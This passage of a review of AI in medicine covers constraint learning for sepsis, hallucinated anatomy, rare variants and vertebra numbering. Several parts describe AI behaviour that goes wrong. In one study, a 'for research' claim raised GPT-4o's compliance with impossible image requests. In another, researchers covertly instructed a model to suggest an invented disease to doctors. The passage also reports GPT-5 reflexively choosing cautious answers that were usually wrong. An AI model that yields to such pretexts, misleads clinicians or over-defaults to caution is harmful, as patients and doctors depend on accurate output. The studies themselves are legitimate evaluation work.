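Whether the program explains the doctors' choices by a penalty or a ban can change the dose chosen for the next patient. Liu and colleagues show this with an example about choosing a route, and the same reasoning applies to doses. Suppose a policy always picks the dose with the highest total, and the program explains the doctors' choice of 0.3 by a penalty of 1.5 on 0.9. The higher dose is then worth 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, less than the 2 for 0.3. In a new patient who responds poorly to 0.3, that dose may be worth only 1, and the policy will switch to 0.9. If the program had inferred a ban on 0.9 instead, the policy would stay at 0.3. The ban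 is right if 0.9 would kill this patient too, but if doctors avoided 0.9 only because a lower dose usually worked, the penalty is right.

Researchers usually respond by assuming that the reward is known, so they only have to infer the limits. This resolves the mathematical problem better than the medical one, because the assumed reward may leave out some of the doctors' goals. In sepsis, researchers wrote a reward formula that contains only the SOFA score. If doctors also hold back a drug because of a side effect that the score doesn't measure, the program will infer a limit from their restraint. Fang and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because the learned cost can make up for what a simple reward leaves out. That may produce a better policy, but the cost then mixes limits with goals, so nobody can read it as a list of what doctors forbid.

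The reward can be hard to infer even when the limits are known. Without limits, and under standard assumptions, expert behaviour determines the reward except for changes that never affect which policy is best. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that this is no longer true when a limit actually restricts the expert. In the example, if 0.9 is forbidden, doctors would behave the same way whether its reward was 3 or 30.

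An inferred limit may also come before the point where harm occurs. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) describes a learned limit as marking the states from which failure has become unavoidable. Doctors might avoid a certain amount of fluid because the lungs will later fail whatever they do next, even if the fluid does no harm at that moment. This limit is useful for a program to learn, but it depends on the patient's kidneys and on which treatments the hospital has. It may be wrong for a hospital that can remove the fluid by dialysis.

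### Separating shared limits from personal preferences

Comparing doctors with different preferences could help separate limits from preferences. If one doctor favours fluids and another favours early vasopressors, but neither ever exceeds a certain dose, a shared limit becomes a more likely explanation. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, tried this idea on a simple grid. They generated ten routes for a traveller who prefers grass and ten for one who prefers rocks, with water forbidden to both. The program wasn't told which traveller took which route. It repeatedly sorted the routes into groups, estimated what each group preferred, and marked squares as forbidden whenever this made the whole set of routes more likely.

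The program identified the water as forbidden, but it also forbade some dry squares that neither traveller had visited. It would presumably make the same mistake with a safe treatment that no doctor in the dataset had reason to use. Because the program can forbid only squares that nobody visited, one doctor's error in hospital records would be enough to make a dangerous dose look permitted.

*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) uses stronger evidence than an action's absence from the records. If a small change would have earned an expert more reward and the expert didn't make it, a limit probably prevented it. For example, if doctors stop at a dose of 0.3 while the reward is still rising, that suggests a limit at 0.3. If the reward levels off there, they had no reason to go further, so stopping isn't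 evidence of a limit. The program learns how the system responds to small changes and uses this to generate more rewarding alternatives near each expert action. These serve as examples of what the limit rules out, so the program needs no records of real violations.

The researchers tested the method on simulated robots, whose experts were close to optimal by design, unlike doctors. A doctor may stop at 0.3 out of habit, or because nobody knows whether 0.35 would help. Fang and colleagues assumed that the doctors in their records respected every limit and achieved the highest possible reward, but they acknowledge that this may not be true.

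*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) presents a method that allows for some of this uncertainty. It weighs an action's expected reward against an estimate of its safety, so a policy needn't avoid every action the experts didn't take. But someone still has to decide how much risk a given reward justifies.

### Using written guidelines instead

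Some limits on sepsis treatment are already written down, so a program doesn't have to infer them. Liang, Pan and Xiong (2026), in *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness*, trained a policy on measurements and clinical notes from MIMIC-III to choose among nine combinations of fluid and vasopressor. They then trained a second version with a limit on how often it broke rules based on the Surviving Sepsis Campaign's guidelines. The rules forbid, for example, high doses of vasopressor before the patient has had enough fluid, and continued aggressive fluids once the patient is stable. The constraint is soft because the limit allows an average of 0.10 violations per step.

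| | Guideline violations | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 7.9% | 0.528 |
| Policy without the constraint | 13.1% | 0.679 |
| Policy with the constraint | 5.3% | 0.662 |

The constraint cut violations by more than half, while the estimated value hardly fell. Clinical notes also helped. Without them, the unconstrained policy broke the rules in 18.2% of decisions, which suggests that some violations came from misjudging the patient's condition.

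The values were estimated with fitted Q-evaluation, and the clinicians' estimate of 0.528 looks too low. The reward is 1 if a patient survives and −1 if the patient dies, discounted by 1% per step over at most 18 steps. Since 13.2% of patients died, the clinicians' actual value should be at least 0.59, unless the test patients were much sicker than the rest. The gap between 0.59 and 0.528 is nearly half the constrained policy's apparent advantage.

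The violation rates are more reliable because they only require checking each action against the rules. But a lower rate isn't necessarily better. Clinicians broke the rules in 7.9% of decisions, and some of those were probably mistakes. Others may have been justified exceptions, such as starting a vasopressor early in a patient whose heart couldn't cope with more fluid. The rate alone doesn't show whether the constrained policy avoided the mistakes, the exceptions or both.

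A doctor can read written rules and object to them. The Constraint Transformer's cost function is stored in a network's weights, where an error is much harder to find. But a policy could follow every written guideline and still make a jump in dose that no doctor would make.

As a next step, Liang and colleagues suggest running the program in shadow mode, where it records what it would recommend while clinicians treat patients as usual. This could help with both approaches. If clinicians also noted why they disagreed with a recommendation, the hospital would have a record of which doses doctors had considered and refused, and why.

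## Invented anatomy in language and image models

A sepsis policy or a heart-segmentation network learns one task from records of that task. General-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini, learn from huge collections of text and pictures in which anatomy is one subject among thousands. Developers don't give them a template of the body or penalize them for producing impossible organs, so the models learn anatomical rules as regularities in the data. In radiology reports, for example, the word before "ganglia" is very often "basal", and in side-view X-rays of the neck the windpipe lies on the same side of the spine as the jaw. A model that has learned enough of these regularities is usually right, and its mistakes still tend to resemble real medical text or images.

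### Learning anatomy from the next word

A language model writes by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, from the text so far and any image that comes with it. Its basic training uses the same cross-entropy loss as segmentation, with words in place of pixels. The loss depends only on the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next, so the name of a body part counts the same as any other word.

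Training a model to predict the next word also rewards it for reproducing people's mistakes as often as people make them. Suppose radiologists write "basilar ganglia" in 2% of the reports where they mean "basal ganglia", a group of structures deep in the brain. The training loss is lowest when the model gives "basilar" a probability of 2% at that point. A program that draws each word at random according to these probabilities will repeat the mistake in about one report in 50. A program that always takes the most probable word won't repeat it, unless something earlier in the report makes the mistake more likely.

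*Why we need to be careful with LLMs in medicine* argues that models trained to predict the next word produce coherent text without genuinely understanding it. That is hard to establish from the training method alone, because a model needs a lot of information about brains to predict the next word of a brain report well. But the training loss doesn't require that information to be consistent or to come from the scan being described.

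*Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini* (2024) introduced Med-Gemini, a family of Google's Gemini models further trained on medical data. One of them described a chest X-ray as showing overinflated lungs and an increased "ap diameter", the depth of the chest from front to back. The X-ray was a frontal view, and a radiologist who reviewed the output noted that doctors usually judge this depth from the side. The radiologist called the phrase a hallucination, the usual term for confident output that is false or has no basis in the input.

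The phrase probably came from the training reports. Radiologists often write one report after looking at both a frontal and a side view, but Google trained the model to produce the report from the frontal view alone. The model could therefore learn that overinflated lungs and a deep chest go together in reports. The statement may have been true of this patient, but the model had no measurement to base it on.

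### The "basilar ganglia" case

Another Med-Gemini model writes reports on 3D CT scans. In a preprint dated 6 May 2024, Google presented one of its head scan reports as an example of a correct result. The report lists an "old left basilar ganglia infarct" (an infarct is tissue that has died from lack of blood). The brain has no basilar ganglia. It has basal ganglia, which help control movement, and a basilar artery, which supplies the brainstem.

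The Verge's *Google's healthcare AI made up a body part* (2025) reports that Bryan Moore, a neurologist, noticed the error and told Google, which changed "basilar" to "basal" in its blog post without announcing the correction. After Moore complained publicly, Google restored the original wording and added a caption saying that "basilar" was a "common mis-transcription" that the model had learned from its training data, and that the meaning of the report was unchanged. The preprint, which had more than 50 authors, still contained the error when the article appeared in August 2025.

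There is a good case for Google's reading. Only one plausible structure fits the word "ganglia", so a radiologist would probably understand the phrase immediately. A Google spokesperson also said that the model had found an infarct missing from the radiologist's own report. If so, the model did the hard part, finding the infarct, and got a name slightly wrong. The infarct was also old, so nobody would have rushed the patient into emergency treatment for a blocked basilar artery.

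Maulin Shah, chief medical information officer of Providence, an American system of 51 hospitals, called the error "super dangerous". Doctors typically treat problems in the two places very differently, and a hurried reader could mistake which one was meant. Shah also worried that errors would spread. At Providence, someone had mistakenly recorded a cancer result as negative, and an AI tool that read the notes kept repeating it. Michael Pencina, chief data scientist at Duke Health, thought the error was much more likely a hallucination than a typo, but said the real question was what consequences it would have.

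The two readings are compatible. Google's caption doesn't state how often "basilar ganglia" appears in the training reports, which are private, but the explanation fits how these models learn. It also supports much of the critics' point. A radiologist who mistypes the name still knows which structure it refers to, but the model apparently learned the error the same way it learned correct anatomy, and nothing in the system checked that the structure existed.

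The rest of the report is more worrying than the misnamed structure. Right after reporting an infarct, the model wrote that no infarction was visible. It also wrote "no bleed, mass effect, midline shift or abnormal intracranial fluid is seen", which appears word for word in the radiologist's report on the same scan, probably because both used a stock phrase. The model seems to have strung together several such all-clear phrases without making them agree with the infarct it had reported.

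A program could catch a non-existent structure by looking up every term in an ontology such as the Foundational Model of Anatomy, but this check would miss real terms used for findings the patient doesn't have. Google had a radiologist compare the model's reports on 92 head and neck scans with the original ones, and only 53% of the model's reports would have led to correct treatment. The errors that would have led to the wrong treatment were split about evenly between missed findings and invented ones, such as cysts or bleeding around the brain, which suggests that about one report in five contained a serious invented finding. Bleeding around the brain is anatomically possible, so only the scan can show that a patient doesn't have it.

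### General models and medical models

*Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) compared seven general-purpose models with four that had further medical training on seven tasks, and found that the medical models generally hallucinated more often. It counted an output as a hallucination if it was false, illogical or unsupported by clinical evidence in a way that could alter a medical decision. The median general model gave hallucination-free answers 76.6% of the time, and the median medical model 51.3%.

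Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.6%, and more than 97% when prompted to reason step by step. MedGemma, a medical model that Google released in 2025, scored between 28.6% and 61.9%. Step-by-step reasoning significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of the comparisons. Physicians who examined the remaining errors traced 64 to 72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or the order of events rather than missing knowledge. In a survey of 70 clinicians, 91.8% had come across medical hallucinations and 84.7% thought they could harm patients.

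The researchers conclude that safety comes from broad training and strong reasoning, not from specialisation. Their comparison is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because medical models are often much smaller than the leading general ones. A fairer test would compare similar models with and without medical training. Google's 2024 preprint comes closer to this. Med-Gemini correctly answered 84.8% of yes-or-no questions from the Slake collection of medical images, compared with 70.4% for an ordinary Gemini model. But Google had trained Med-Gemini on other questions from the same collection, so the gain may not carry over to unfamiliar tasks.

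Small changes in a question can also change the answer. MedGemma identified a rib problem on an X-ray when Judy Gichoya, a radiologist at Emory University, included the patient's age and sex, but it described a normal chest when she left them out. *Trustworthy Medical Imaging with Large Language Models* (Das, Sakib and Ahmed, 2025) tested six chatbots on an image of a patient with fluid around both lungs. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the right answer, three others put the fluid on one side only, and Claude Sonnet 4 found none. All six answers describe a possible chest, so a check for impossible anatomy would have missed the four errors.

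General and specialised models also seem to make different kinds of errors. *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026) reports that general models mostly kept to the case but added details. For one kidney patient, GPT-5 introduced an irregular heartbeat and high uric acid, neither of which was a focus of the physicians' answers. BianCang, a specialised Chinese medicine model, diagnosed "Feiwei disease" in 42 of 60 answers, including those for the kidney patient and a patient with metastatic breast cancer.

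A model that defaults to one diagnosis could still score well in a clinic where most patients have that disease. Gonehal, Wen and Novey point out in *The Hallucination Dependence Index* that the usual scores can't distinguish such a model from one that uses the evidence about the patient. Their test keeps the prompt the same, changes only the evidence, and measures how much of the hallucination goes away.

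In an April 2026 study described by Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), Succi and colleagues gave 29 written cases to 21 models. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*, the models included GPT-5, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Grok 4, and all of them reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time. But all of them failed more than 80% of the time to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis, the list of diseases that a doctor should still consider. Medical students scored the answers against a standard reference manual, and such high failure rates for every model may partly reflect a strict standard. Still, an invented or irrelevant disease can appear in the list even when the final diagnosis is correct.

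### Impossible pictures

Image generators make errors that are easier to see. In *Expert Validation of Synthetic Cervical Spine Radiographs*, Barr, Karmur and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model on 4,963 side-view X-rays of the neck and generated 27,000 new images. They checked the images by hand and discarded 6,937, just over a quarter, for gross abnormalities. Some of these had the windpipe behind the spine, and others had the front and back parts of the spine reversed.

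These mistakes may come from learning a regularity instead of the rule behind it. The generated necks faced both left and right, so the real ones presumably did too. The windpipe is therefore sometimes to the left of the spine and sometimes to the right, but always in front of it. A model that combines the windpipe of a left-facing neck with the spine of a right-facing one draws each part correctly but arranges them incorrectly.

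Most of the remaining images were good enough that specialists could rarely pick out the real X-ray among them. The researchers warn that they may have missed some abnormal images, and they recommend automatic filters. But such filters need explicit rules, and the researchers describe implausible anatomy only with the two examples above and then "etc." A program couldn't work from that description as people who know what a neck looks like could.

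Das and colleagues deliberately asked models for impossible images. When they requested an abdominal CT scan showing an injured radioulnar joint, which connects the two forearm bones, Gemini 2.5 Flash drew forearm bones on top of the abdominal organs. The paper is inconsistent about whether GPT-4o refused this request or drew part of a lower arm. A real abdominal scan can include a forearm if the patient's arm lies alongside the body, but the bones would be beside the abdomen. The researchers also asked for a chest X-ray showing broken toes. GPT-4o drew a chest with fingers over it, while Gemini produced separate images of a chest and a foot, with text saying that a chest X-ray can't show toes.

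| Model (2025 test) | Images produced for 50 impossible requests | With a claim that the image was for research |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 46% |

These percentages mostly measure how often the models refused, not how much anatomy they had learned. A medical illustrator could also draw a forearm in an abdomen if a client insisted. Mentioning research raised GPT-4o's rate by 28 percentage points without making the anatomy any more possible, so the refusals must have depended on more than anatomy. The fingers are better evidence of an anatomical error, because the researchers had asked for toes.

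### Doctors and a disease that doesn't exist

An invented disease is harder to recognise than a forearm in the abdomen. A researcher made up a condition called bixonimania to test chatbots. *'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease*, an article for nurses about an investigation in *Nature*, reports that ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Perplexity presented the condition as real.

In *Hallucination by proxy in LLM-assisted differential diagnosis* (2026), Le Guellec and colleagues at Lille University Hospital and elsewhere tested whether doctors would notice when a language model suggested an invented disease. Yamashita (2026) reports for the Japanese news site ITmedia that 41 doctors made diagnoses from brain MRI scans with the model's help. The researchers had secretly instructed the model to suggest the invented disease, "neurocadmiumatosis", as the most likely diagnosis.

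Eighteen of the doctors, or 44%, included it in their own lists of possible diagnoses. All 18 were among the 26 doctors with six months or less of training in neuroradiology, the reading of brain and spine scans. None of the 15 with more training did, but with a group that small, the true rate among more experienced doctors could still be as high as about 18%.

Of the 18 doctors who included the disease, 15 put it second or third, below the correct diagnosis. Their median confidence in it was 37%, compared with 80% for their first choice. The model's help raised the whole group's accuracy from 52% to 61%, and doctors who accepted the invented disease improved as much as those who rejected it.

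The experiment measures how often doctors accept an invented disease when a model suggests one, not how often models invent diseases without being told to. The doctors' behaviour was fairly reasonable, because "neurocadmiumatosis" follows the usual pattern of medical names and suggests cadmium deposits in the nervous system. No doctor has heard of every rare disease, and colleagues and textbooks almost never mention one that doesn't exist, so a trainee has little reason to check.

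*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports a larger experiment with similar results. Forty-six physicians each made 16 decisions about skin conditions with a model's help. The researchers didn't tell them in advance that some of the model's answers or citations were wrong. The help made the physicians more accurate overall but also led them to rely on false information.

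An average gain in accuracy can therefore hide a new kind of error. A doctor in Lille who listed the right disease first and neurocadmiumatosis second still had the correct leading diagnosis, but in a hospital the same doctor might also have ordered a cadmium test.

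## Patients whose anatomy breaks the rule

A rule that holds for nearly every patient can mislead a model about the few it doesn't fit. Most people have five lumbar (lower back) vertebrae, but some have six. A model that relies too heavily on the usual number may report five even when the scan shows six, and so miss an anatomical variant, a real structure that differs from the usual anatomy.

### How a correct prior can hide a sixth vertebra

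Bayes' rule combines a prior, which is what the model assumes before it looks at the case, with the evidence from the scan. In terms of odds:

odds after the scan = odds before the scan × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the image would be if the patient had six lumbar vertebrae instead of five. Suppose 5% of patients have a sixth, so the odds before the scan are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. If the likelihood ratio is 10, the odds become 10 to 19 and the probability of six is 10/29, or about 34%, so a model that picks the more likely answer reports five.

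Such a model can look very accurate. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a sixth lumbar vertebra, and a certain sign appears on the scans of half of those 50 and 5% of the other 950. About 73 patients have the sign, but only 25 of them have six lumbar vertebrae. If the scans contain no stronger evidence, the model predicts five for everybody. It is right for 95% of patients but misses the extra vertebra in all 50 who have one.

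Better evidence can outweigh the prior. A second, independent sign that also favours six by ten to one would raise the odds to 100 to 19, or 84%. Extra fingers or toes are much rarer than extra vertebrae, at about one in 800 to 2,700 births, so the evidence has to be stronger. But a clear photograph of six fingers should easily favour six by more than 2,700 to one. If a model still reports five, it must have failed to use the evidence, since a correct prior can't explain the error.

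### Six fingers and one kidney

In *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*, Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025) tested whether vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, make this mistake. They matched 100 images of unusual anatomy from public medical collections with 100 images of usual anatomy. The set includes X-rays, CT and MRI slices, ultrasound images and photographs. One variant is the horseshoe kidney, in which the two kidneys are fused at their lower ends. It occurs in about one person in 500.

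The questions were simple, such as how many kidneys the image shows or which side of the body the tip of the heart is on. For unusual images, the usual answer was always wrong, so a model couldn't score well by repeating it. The researchers removed markings that gave the answer away and chose CT and MRI slices that showed enough to answer the question.

They tested 25 models, including four medical ones. Average accuracy was 71% on usual anatomy and 28% on unusual anatomy. These are some of the results:

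| | Usual anatomy | Unusual anatomy |
|---|---|---|
| Three medical students (average) | 91.2% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5 | 79.9% | 43.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.0% | 40.0% |
| MedGemma 4B (medical) | 69.9% | 33.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 81.1% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 87.0% | 18.0% |

Many of the wrong answers described textbook anatomy. The models reported two separate kidneys in 96% of cases where the kidneys had fused, and five digits in 74% of cases with more than five.

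The students may have had an advantage, because anyone who works through 200 images, half of them unusual, soon starts to expect unusual ones, while the models answered each question separately. But when Mayer and colleagues warned eight models that the image might show non-standard anatomy, accuracy on unusual images rose by 4 to 14 percentage points for seven of them and fell by 6 for the eighth, so the lack of warning explains only a small part of the gap.

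Other remedies did no better. The largest Qwen3-VL model had over 100 times as many parameters as the smallest, but accuracy on unusual anatomy rose only from 25.0% to 25.9%. Giving three leading models more time to reason changed their accuracy by 1 to 4 points. Showing models a usual and an unusual example with the correct answers didn't close the gap, and neither did asking them to draw a box around each structure before counting. Gemini 2.5 Pro drew the right number of boxes on 83.7% of the usual images and 9.9% of the unusual ones.

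The researchers then reversed the prior by telling the models that the image probably showed unusual anatomy, suggesting an unusual answer, and asking for a different one only if the image clearly supported it. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 44% to 95% on unusual images, where the suggested answer was correct, but fell from 80% to 42% on usual images, where it was wrong. GPT-5 could evidently read many of the usual images correctly, but one misleading sentence often changed its answer from right to wrong.

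### Left and right from the textbook

Wolf, Hillenhagen and colleagues (2025), in *Your other Left!*, looked for the same tendency by altering images of ordinary patients. They randomly flipped and rotated slices from abdominal CT scans and asked the models yes-or-no questions, such as whether the left kidney was below the stomach. Half the correct answers were yes. GPT-4o, Llama 3.2, Pixtral and JanusPro all scored about 50%, no better than guessing.

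For the left-right questions, the researchers also compared each answer with textbook anatomy. GPT-4o's answers matched the image 51% of the time and the textbook 76% of the time. For Pixtral, the figures were 51% and 57%. The other two models matched the image about 50% of the time and the textbook at most 55% of the time, so there is little evidence that they relied on anatomy. They also had trouble saying where markers lay on a blank page.

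When the researchers put letters on the organs and asked whether A was below B, GPT-4o scored over 85%. With the same letters and the organ names in the question, it scored 60%. *When Vision-Language Models Look but Don't See* (Bravo, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in endoscopy. On rotated images, GPT-4o's accuracy was 87% when the question used only markers and 46% when it used anatomical terms.

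The wording may explain part of this. To a radiologist, "right" normally means the patient's right, which doesn't change when someone flips the image. GPT-4o may have read the question that way, although Wolf and colleagues had told the models to answer from the image and not from anatomy. Answering from standard anatomy would still be dangerous for a patient with situs inversus, whose organs are mirrored. That patient's scan looks much like a flipped scan of someone else, so the model will put the liver on the wrong side.

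The problem may begin before the model generates any text. Akash and colleagues (2026), in *Do Medical Vision Models Reason About Anatomy?*, studied image encoders, the components that turn a picture into numbers for the rest of the system. Ten of the 13 versions they tested identified which of two organs lay to the left with at least 96% accuracy in one CT collection, but all of them fell to between 49% and 70% in another. The researchers suggest that the encoders had learned where organs usually lie instead of comparing positions in the image. But several versions also identified the orientation of the new slices less accurately than chance, which could happen if the second collection stored its slices turned a different way.

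### Tests on 2026 models

No published study appears to have repeated the tests in *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* or *Your other Left!* on the leading models of late 2026, but two studies from November 2026 tested such models on related tasks.

The more encouraging study concerns congenital heart disease, in which the heart forms abnormally before birth. *CHD-Bench* (Krishnan P, Vasu and colleagues, 2026) let models examine 247 heart scans by moving through the slices and turning a 3D view. Gemini 4 Argon did best, ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. On one public collection, it found 72% of the defects, averaged over defect types, compared with 91% for clinicians. It had no special training on these defects, so a 2026 model can report very unusual anatomy. But the prompt listed the possible defects, which signaled that the anatomy was likely to be abnormal. Scans of patients whose doctors suspect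 nothing would be a harder test.

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision–Language Models*, erased lesions from medical images and asked nine models whether the lesions were there. The models, which included GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon, still reported 41 to 62% of the erased lesions. Some erasures probably left traces, because two trainee doctors also reported a finding in 55% of their readings of erased images. The evidence is stronger for colonoscopy, where the doctors' readings suggested that the erasures had worked and the models still reported 45% of the erased polyps. The expectation here came from the question, since asking about a polyp suggests that there is one, but it outweighed the image much as an expectation about anatomy can.

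### Why counting vertebrae goes wrong

Misnumbering the vertebrae can lead a surgeon to operate on the wrong one. The spine usually has seven cervical vertebrae in the neck, 12 thoracic vertebrae with ribs, and five lumbar vertebrae above the sacrum, the bone at the back of the pelvis. Doctors number each group from the top, so L4 is the fourth lumbar vertebra. *VERIDAH* (Möller, Schoen and colleagues, 2026) examined scans of 6,291 people from a German population study and found four or six lumbar vertebrae in 9.7% of them and 11 or 13 thoracic vertebrae in 5.8%.

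The most reliable way to number vertebrae is to count down from the neck on a scan of the whole spine. But *CTSpinoPelvic1K* (Schwing, Schehr and colleagues, 2026) points out that surgeons usually plan lower-back operations from images of that region alone, so they can't count from the neck. Suppose a patient has six lumbar vertebrae instead of the usual five, and L4 is diseased. A surgeon who assumes there are five and counts up from the sacrum will mistake L6 for L5 and L5 for L4, and so operate one level too low.

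Transitional vertebrae make even the starting point uncertain. They lie at the border between two regions of the spine and have features of both. For example, the lowest lumbar vertebra may have partly fused with the sacrum, or the top segment of the sacrum may have separated from it. An apparent sixth lumbar vertebra could be a true L6, a separated piece of sacrum, or a twelfth thoracic vertebra whose ribs never developed. Schwing and colleagues cite estimates that 10 to 29% of people have a transitional vertebra at the lower border of the lumbar spine. They also cite a rate of about one wrong-level operation in 3,110 spine procedures, with transitional anatomy among the main contributing factors.

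A labelling scheme can make the correct answer impossible. TotalSegmentator, a public collection of 1,204 CT scans and the segmentation program trained on it, has no label for a sixth lumbar vertebra (L6). In terms of Bayes' rule, the prior odds of L6 are zero, and they stay zero whatever the likelihood ratio. Even on a clear scan, the program has to give every vertebra above L6 the wrong number or merge two vertebrae into one.

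### VERIDAH and CTSpinoPelvic1K

VERIDAH is a program that allows for unusual vertebra counts. For each vertebra, a network estimates its number, its region, whether it is the first or last in that region, and whether it is fully visible. A second step adds up these scores and picks the best sequence for the whole scan. It permits 11 to 13 thoracic and four to six lumbar vertebrae, without penalising unusual counts.

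Möller and colleagues illustrate this with an invented scan of four vertebrae. The program has to choose between the usual sequence and one with a thirteenth thoracic vertebra, T13. Higher scores are better:

| Evidence included | T11, T12, L1, L2 | T11, T12, T13, L1 |
|---|---|---|
| Number and region | 2.80 | 2.60 |
| Also whether first or last in region | 3.30 | 4.10 |
| Also visibility | 2.87 | 2.58 |

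The evidence about where regions begin and end favours T13. But most of it comes from the bottom vertebra, which is barely in the picture, so the program gives that vertebra a tenth of the usual weight and returns to the ordinary sequence.

On 365 CT scans, VERIDAH numbered every vertebra correctly in 99.2% of patients, compared with 77.8% for an earlier method. The gap was larger for unusual anatomy. VERIDAH identified 96.3% of the unusual numbers of thoracic vertebrae and 97.2% of the unusual lumbar numbers, while the earlier method identified 11.1% and 61.1%. On 1,000 MRI scans, VERIDAH identified 87.8% of the unusual thoracic numbers, compared with 27.6% for the better of two other methods.

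The CT percentages come from only about 27 thoracic and 36 lumbar cases, and VERIDAH trained on scans from the same sources as the test scans. VERIDAH also needs another program to locate the vertebrae first. Still, the improvement from 11% to 96% is too large to attribute to chance.

The scans behind VERIDAH's CT results aren't public, but CTSpinoPelvic1K is a public collection of 802 CT scans with labels for L6, T13 and ribs on lumbar vertebrae. Eighteen scans show an L6 and 16 show a lumbar rib, but none has a T13. Schwing and colleagues used the collection to show that a program can sometimes name a vertebra without counting. A simple classifier distinguished T12 from L1 by shape alone with 97.3% accuracy. They didn't try this at the border with the sacrum, where surgeons also need it, because the collection has too few transitional cases.

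The labels partly depend on the usual rule. In two of the scans, a pair of short ribs sits above four lumbar vertebrae without ribs. The annotators called the short ribs lumbar ribs in one patient and twelfth ribs in the other. According to Schwing and colleagues, they based this choice on the convention of five lumbar vertebrae, since nothing about the ribs settled the matter. A model trained on these labels will learn that convention along with the anatomy.

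### When a correction removes the finding

A penalty on unusual anatomy can hide a variant that the network has detected. When Möller and colleagues added a large enough penalty for unusual counts to VERIDAH, it rarely reported unusual counts. The earlier CT method also has such a penalty, but the penalty explains little of its poor result. The method found 11.1% of the unusual thoracic counts with the penalty and 14.8% without it, probably a difference of one patient.

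Repairing a heart mask carries the same risk. In a patient with a hole in the wall between the ventricles, a correct mask shows the two blood-filled chambers touching. This breaks one of Painchaud and colleagues' 16 rules, so their program would move the mask to a nearby valid shape and could close the hole. Closing it would raise the validity rate but remove the finding from the mask, and the Dice score would hardly change if the hole was only a few pixels wide.

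The danger depends on whether the disease breaks the rule. An enlarged ventricle is still a closed chamber in one piece, so a rule against holes does no harm. Limits on size or roundness might cause harm, unless developers set them using patients with that disease. Researchers tested much of this work on the ACDC collection, which has no group with congenital heart disease, so those tests couldn't measure how often a repair closes a real hole.

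A training penalty with fixed target counts, such as one piece and one hole, penalizes the network for drawing a congenital defect correctly. Betti matching uses the expert's mask as its target, so it rewards the network for keeping a defect that the expert drew. Neither penalty helps much if the training scans contain no defects.

Surgery also creates exceptions. A landmark model can still draw a lung that has been removed, and a size check can reject the correct outline of a muscle that surgery has made much smaller. Both errors hide the change that a doctor comparing scans from before and after the operation would want to see.

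### Keeping the exception

The most direct remedy is to train on more unusual patients. When Möller and colleagues relabelled their training scans as if everyone had twelve thoracic vertebrae, VERIDAH found only 26% of the unusual thoracic counts on CT, down from 96%. Their normal training also used each unusual case four times as often as an ordinary one. In the example at the start of this section, this fourfold weighting would change the prior odds from 1 to 19 to 4 to 19. The same image would then give a probability of 68% instead of 34%, so the model would report six. Since only 34% of patients with such an image have six, about two in three of these reports would be false alarms, which may be acceptable if a second look takes little effort.

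There may never be enough examples of the rarest variants. Situs inversus affects about one person in 10,000, so 100,000 scans would include only about ten cases. Gurram describes a small model, trained to notice erased lesions, that had seen too few cases of another condition. It reported only 9.6% of the erased lesions as present, far fewer than the leading models did, but it missed all 48 collapsed lungs in an outside collection. Its first stage of training had included only four images of collapsed lungs. After retraining with more, it found 53 of 100 in new patients.

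A developer can also make the prior depend on what doctors know about the patient. If 30% of patients with a certain rib abnormality had a sixth lumbar vertebra, the same ten-to-one evidence from the image would give a probability of 81%. Heart templates for each congenital diagnosis use the same approach. But a wrong diagnosis would supply a wrong prior, and GPT-5's fall from 80% to 42% shows how much harm a wrong prior can do when a model gives it too much weight.

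The third option is to leave the output alone and flag the case for a person to review. A flag can be worthwhile even when the unusual answer is the less likely one. If missing a sixth vertebra is ten times as bad as an unnecessary check, a check is worthwhile whenever the probability of a sixth vertebra is above 1/11, or about 9%. At 34%, the system should warn the surgeon and perhaps suggest a scan of the whole spine.

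The general-purpose models in *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* were poor at raising such warnings. Mayer and colleagues let the models answer "Unsure", but the models did so for only 2.5% of the unusual images. When asked whether anything looked atypical, most models said yes for most images, both usual and unusual. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro named the relevant variant in only 34% of the unusual images it flagged. On a set of treatment questions, GPT-5 was right for 89% of unusual images and 23% of usual ones, apparently because it nearly always chose the more cautious option.

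Schwing and colleagues used a narrower kind of flag to find metal implants. A program marked very bright objects near the bones, and a person confirmed or rejected each one, confirming implants in 11 scans. One patient had metal cages between two vertebrae, which a program that measures only the gap between bones would have mislabeled as a fusion present from birth.

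## Checking outputs and checking the rules themselves

When a program flags a heart mask because the two ventricles touch, the network may have drawn the wall between them badly, or the patient may have a hole in that wall. The program establishes only that the mask breaks the rule, and deciding whether the rule is right for this patient takes different evidence.

### What an automatic checker does

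The simplest checks need only the mask. To count pieces, a program starts at one labelled pixel, spreads to every connected pixel with the same label, and starts again from any labelled pixel it hasn't reached. A hole is a patch of other labels from which the same spreading never reaches the edge of the image. To check contacts, the program looks for neighbouring pixels whose labels should never touch. To measure volume, it multiplies the number of pixels by the size of each. The validity rates reported for CNVAE came from checks like these.

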